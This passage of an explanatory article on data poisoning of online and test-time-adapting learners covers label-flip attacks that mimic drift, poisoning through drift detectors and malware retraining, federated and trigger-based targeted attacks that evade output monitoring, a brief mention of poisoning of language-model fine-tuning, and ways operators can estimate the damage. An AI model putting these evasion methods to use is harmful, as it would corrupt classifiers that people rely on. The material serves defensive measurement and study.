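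The evaluator must choose how many changes to allow the reference, and the gap depends on that choice. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 labels in the reversed stream are accidental mistakes, spread evenly over both halves, and the reference can use only the original rule and its opposite. With these mistakes, the learner's error is 14% without an attack and 24% with one.

| Switches allowed | Reference's error | Gap, clean run | Gap, poisoned run |
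|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | −36 | −26 |
| 1 | 5% | +9 | +19 |
| 21 | 4% | +10 | +20 |
| 101 | 0% | +14 | +24 |

The first switch follows a real change. Each later pair of switches avoids an error on a single mislabelled example by changing to the opposite rule for one round and then back. No learner could have predicted those mislabelled examples, so the 5 points added to the gap between the second row and the last row reflect only luck. The difference between the clean and poisoned gaps is 10 points in every row because the reference cancels out.

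At the extreme, the reference uses the best model for each round separately. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptivity and Non-stationarity*, call regret against this reference worst-case dynamic regret and warn that minimising it leads to overfitting when the examples are random draws from one distribution. They also note that, without some limit on change, no algorithm can guarantee dynamic regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds. For instance, if a fair coin decides each label, a learner is wrong half the time on average, while this reference is never wrong.

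One common limit is on the path length P, the total distance the comparator moves between rounds. For convex losses, under standard conditions, the best possible regret bound over T rounds is of order √(T(1 + P)). Ignoring constants, the bound for 10,000 rounds is 100 if the comparator never moves and 200 if P is 3. If P is 9,999, it is 10,000, which guarantees nothing when the loss per round is at most 1.

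A researcher can also penalise each switch instead of setting a maximum number. *Revisiting Smoothed Online Learning* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) adds such a penalty to the losses of both the learner and the comparator, since changing a decision can be expensive, as when a data centre adjusts how many servers it runs. A penalty also helps to choose a reference. In the noisy stream, the halfway switch saves 450 errors, while avoiding the error on one mislabelled example takes two switches. Any penalty between 0.5 and 450 errors per switch therefore selects the reference with one switch. When such a wide range of penalties gives the same answer, the choice of reference is fairly safe.

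### Attacks that look like change

Just after the labels reverse, a filter that examines only the data can't distinguish honest examples from those of an attacker who flips labels, because in both cases the inputs are familiar and the labels contradict the current model.

If the distance and Slab filters kept their original class centres, the learner would keep applying the old rule after a genuine reversal. In the earlier example, both filters discarded a +1 example at (−2, 0), the centre of the −1 class. After a reversal, honest +1 examples would lie around that point, and either filter would discard most of them.

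A defence that waits longer before adapting can still add a lot of error. Suppose it ignores contradictory examples until 100 have arrived in a row, and this blocks all the poison. After the reversal, the learner follows the old rule for 100 extra rounds and makes 100 extra errors. Its error is 20% with or without an attack, while the undefended learner's error is 10% without an attack and 20% with one. The defence reduces the attack damage from 10 points to zero but adds 10 points of error itself, so the operator gains nothing even under attack.

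On a stable stream, this defence would cause no measured loss in performance. With one reversal in 10,000 examples, the same delay would lower performance by 1 point. Most of the experiments described earlier used a fixed data set, so their measurements of the loss caused by a defence leave out the effect of slow adaptation. Researchers should measure that loss on a stream that changes about as often as the operator expects.

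*Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits with Heterogeneous Arm Classes* (2026) draws a similar theoretical contrast between corruption budgets, which add up alterations to a fixed problem, and budgets that count lasting changes. The reversed stream contains one lasting change, but treating it as corruption gives C = 500. A stream with 100 scattered false labels has C = 100, but counting each label as a switch to a new rule and back gives 200 changes.

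An algorithm designed for changing environments can also handle corruption, though less efficiently. According to *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021), one such algorithm has a regret bound of order √T + C^(1/3) T^(2/3) under corruption. For 10,000 rounds and C = 100, that is about 2,250, compared with 200 for a bound of order √T + C.

#### Poison that enters through the drift detector

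Korycki and Krawczyk describe drift detectors that work in two stages. A warning makes the system start saving recent examples and training a new classifier on them, and a stronger signal makes it replace the old classifier with the new one. If an attacker triggers the warning and then supplies half of the saved examples, 50% of the new classifier's training data is poisoned, however small the attacker's share of the whole stream. False changes can also make the system adapt more slowly to real ones.

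In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) study a system that selects unusual files for retraining. In one of their data sets, the initial classifier trains on about 22,300 programs. A detector then ranks 6,212 newer programs by how far they have drifted from the training data, and in most experiments an analyst inspects the top 500. Because the system retrains on the most drifted files, a poisoned file is more likely to be selected if it looks unusual.

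The attacker adds a hidden pattern to harmless programs, which keep their correct labels, so that the retrained classifier will associate the pattern with harmless software. Malware with the same pattern must later avoid looking unusual, or the analyst will catch it. The pattern must therefore look like drift at first but not afterwards. Yang and colleagues found cases in which attacks fooled the classifier but worked poorly against the detector.

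Drift detectors can also miss real change. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) constructs streams that drift without triggering common detectors, so the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that an old reference still fits the stream.

### Models that adapt while in use

Test-time adaptation adjusts a model to changing inputs without using labels. In the experiments by Su and colleagues described earlier, half of the incoming images came from the attacker. The attacker had the original model but not its updated weights or other users' images, and trained a stand-in model on the service's answers. On ImageNet-C, a large set of corrupted photographs, the frozen model's error was 82.1%. The adaptation method TENT reduced it to 63.5% without an attack, and the most harmful attack raised it to 78.0%. The attack added 14.5 points to TENT's error, but the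 poisoned model's error was still 4.1 points lower than the frozen model's.

Some methods were much harder to damage. ROID, which keeps blending the adapted model with the original, had a clean error of 16.4% on CIFAR10-C. When the researchers spread the poison evenly over the stream, none of the seven attacks raised the error above 19.1%. But none of these attacks was designed for ROID, so a tailored one might do more harm.

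The researchers also added defences to TENT's basic method on CIFAR10-C. Under the high-entropy attack, the error fell from 73.9% to 35.9% when the model learned only from images it was confident about. It fell to 20.1% when the model also had to give consistent answers for altered copies of each image, and to 19.8% when the defence also averaged the weights over time. The last figure almost equals the undefended model's clean error of 19.7%, so the defence's effect on clean error and the attack's damage add up to nearly zero. The study doesn't report the defended model's clean error, so the two effects can't be separated. CoTTA, an adaptation method with similar components, had a clean error of 16.5%. If the defended model had the same clean error, the defence lowered the error by about 3 points before the attack raised it by about the same amount.

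#### When devices share what they learn

*FedPoisonTTP* (Iftee, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) tested adaptation on ten devices that regularly combined their models. Five were malicious and altered half of their own images, so a quarter of all images were poisoned. The table gives errors in percent when the system averaged the devices' updates. The poisoned figures were measured on the five honest devices.

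| Method and images | Frozen model | Clean adaptation | Poisoned adaptation | Gap to frozen model | Gap to clean adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TENT, CIFAR-10-C | 43.34 | 18.81 | 22.05 | −21.29 | +3.24 |
| CoTTA, CIFAR-10-C | 43.34 | 18.39 | 25.18 | −18.16 | +6.79 |
| TENT, CIFAR-100-C | 46.76 | 31.87 | 44.85 | −1.91 | +12.98 |
| CoTTA, CIFAR-100-C | 46.76 | 34.06 | 49.33 | +2.57 | +15.27 |

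The last row is the only case in which the honest devices would have done better with adaptation switched off. The attack removed most, but not quite all, of TENT's benefit on the same images.

The last column may overstate the damage. The study includes runs in which the devices never combined their models, so poison on one device should not have affected another. In those runs, CoTTA's error on the honest devices was still 4.5 points higher in the attack scenario than in the clean one on CIFAR-100-C, and 3.3 points higher on CIFAR-10-C. Part of the reason may be that the clean figures cover all ten devices, while the attack figures cover only the five honest ones. On CIFAR-100-C, even the frozen model did a point worse on those five. If the same differences affected the runs in which devices combined their models, poison from other devices caused about 11 of the 15 points in the last row,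 and about half of the damage shown for CoTTA on CIFAR-10-C.

#### Damage that an average hides

An attacker may want the model to misclassify only certain inputs. In *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-Time Adaptation*, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) put a trigger pattern on 5% of the images and tried to make the model assign them all to one chosen class. They added the attacker's own images to the same batches. In their tests, the service updates the model on each batch before returning predictions for it, so poison can affect the predictions for other images in the same batch.

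The attack, using a wave-like pattern on CIFAR-10-C, succeeded on 90% to 96% of the marked images, depending on the adaptation method. Without the attack, about 3% of them were assigned to the chosen class. Even if every success were a new error, the overall error would rise by less than 5 points. The mix of predicted classes stayed close to that of clean adaptation, so an operator who monitored the outputs without labels would probably have missed the attack. Averaging the model's weights over time cut the success rate to about 14%, but the attacker raised it to 41% by adding blurred, cropped and flipped copies to the poison.

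### Estimating damage in a live system

The operator of a live system usually can't do a clean run, because nobody knows for certain which examples to remove. We know that spammers attacked Gmail's classifier with false reports, for example, but not how much mail it misclassified as a result. To find out, Google would have to estimate what the classifier would have done without those reports.

An operator can replace the clean run with a substitute:

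estimated damage = live learner's error − substitute's error

Both errors should come from the same examples, with labels the operator trusts.

**A frozen copy** is the simplest substitute, since the operator only has to save the model and run it alongside the live one. It works well if the saved model was already accurate and the stream hasn't changed. When the stream changes, the copy becomes less accurate, so comparing the live model with it understates the damage. On ImageNet-C, this comparison would have given an estimate of −4 points for an attack that did 14.5 points of damage. Saving a new copy every week reduces this problem, but a recent copy may already be poisoned.

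**A trusted held-out stream** consists of examples that the attacker can't influence, such as staff-labelled messages from known senders. It is the best way to measure the live learner's current error. The operator can also train a second learner on part of it as a substitute for the clean run, but this learner sees far fewer examples. Suppose the live learner's error is 15% and the clean run's would be 9%. If the second learner's error is 13%, the estimated damage is 2 percentage points instead of 6. The trusted examples must also resemble the rest of the stream and change with it.

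Small samples add uncertainty. Suppose two models differ in accuracy by 6 points, and on 10% of the examples one model is right and the other is wrong. With 400 trusted examples, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 3 points. With 100, it is about 6 points, so the sample is barely large enough to show that there was any damage.

**Replay without suspected examples** comes closest to a clean run. The operator stores the stream, removes whatever looks poisoned, and reruns the same learner from a model saved before the attack. The result depends on the detector. If it finds 60 of 100 poisoned examples and the other 40 cause 2.4 of the 6 points of damage, the replay's error is about 11.4% and the estimated damage is 3.6 points. The missed examples could also cause nearly all the damage. *Phantom Transfer* (2026), which deals with fine-tuning language models, describes poisoning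 that can survive defences applied to the data.

If the detector mistakes a genuine change for an attack and removes honest examples, the replayed learner adapts too slowly. The live learner may then look better than the replayed one even though poison harmed it. A replay also can't show how an attacker who was watching the system would have reacted to a different model.

For most operators, the best option is probably to replay the stream and score both the live and the replayed models on the trusted examples. If the detector removed 90 examples, they can then replay the stream several more times, leaving out 90 random examples each time, to see how much removing any 90 examples changes the score. If those replays also differ from the live run by 3 or 4 points, an estimate of 3.6 points is weak evidence of damage.
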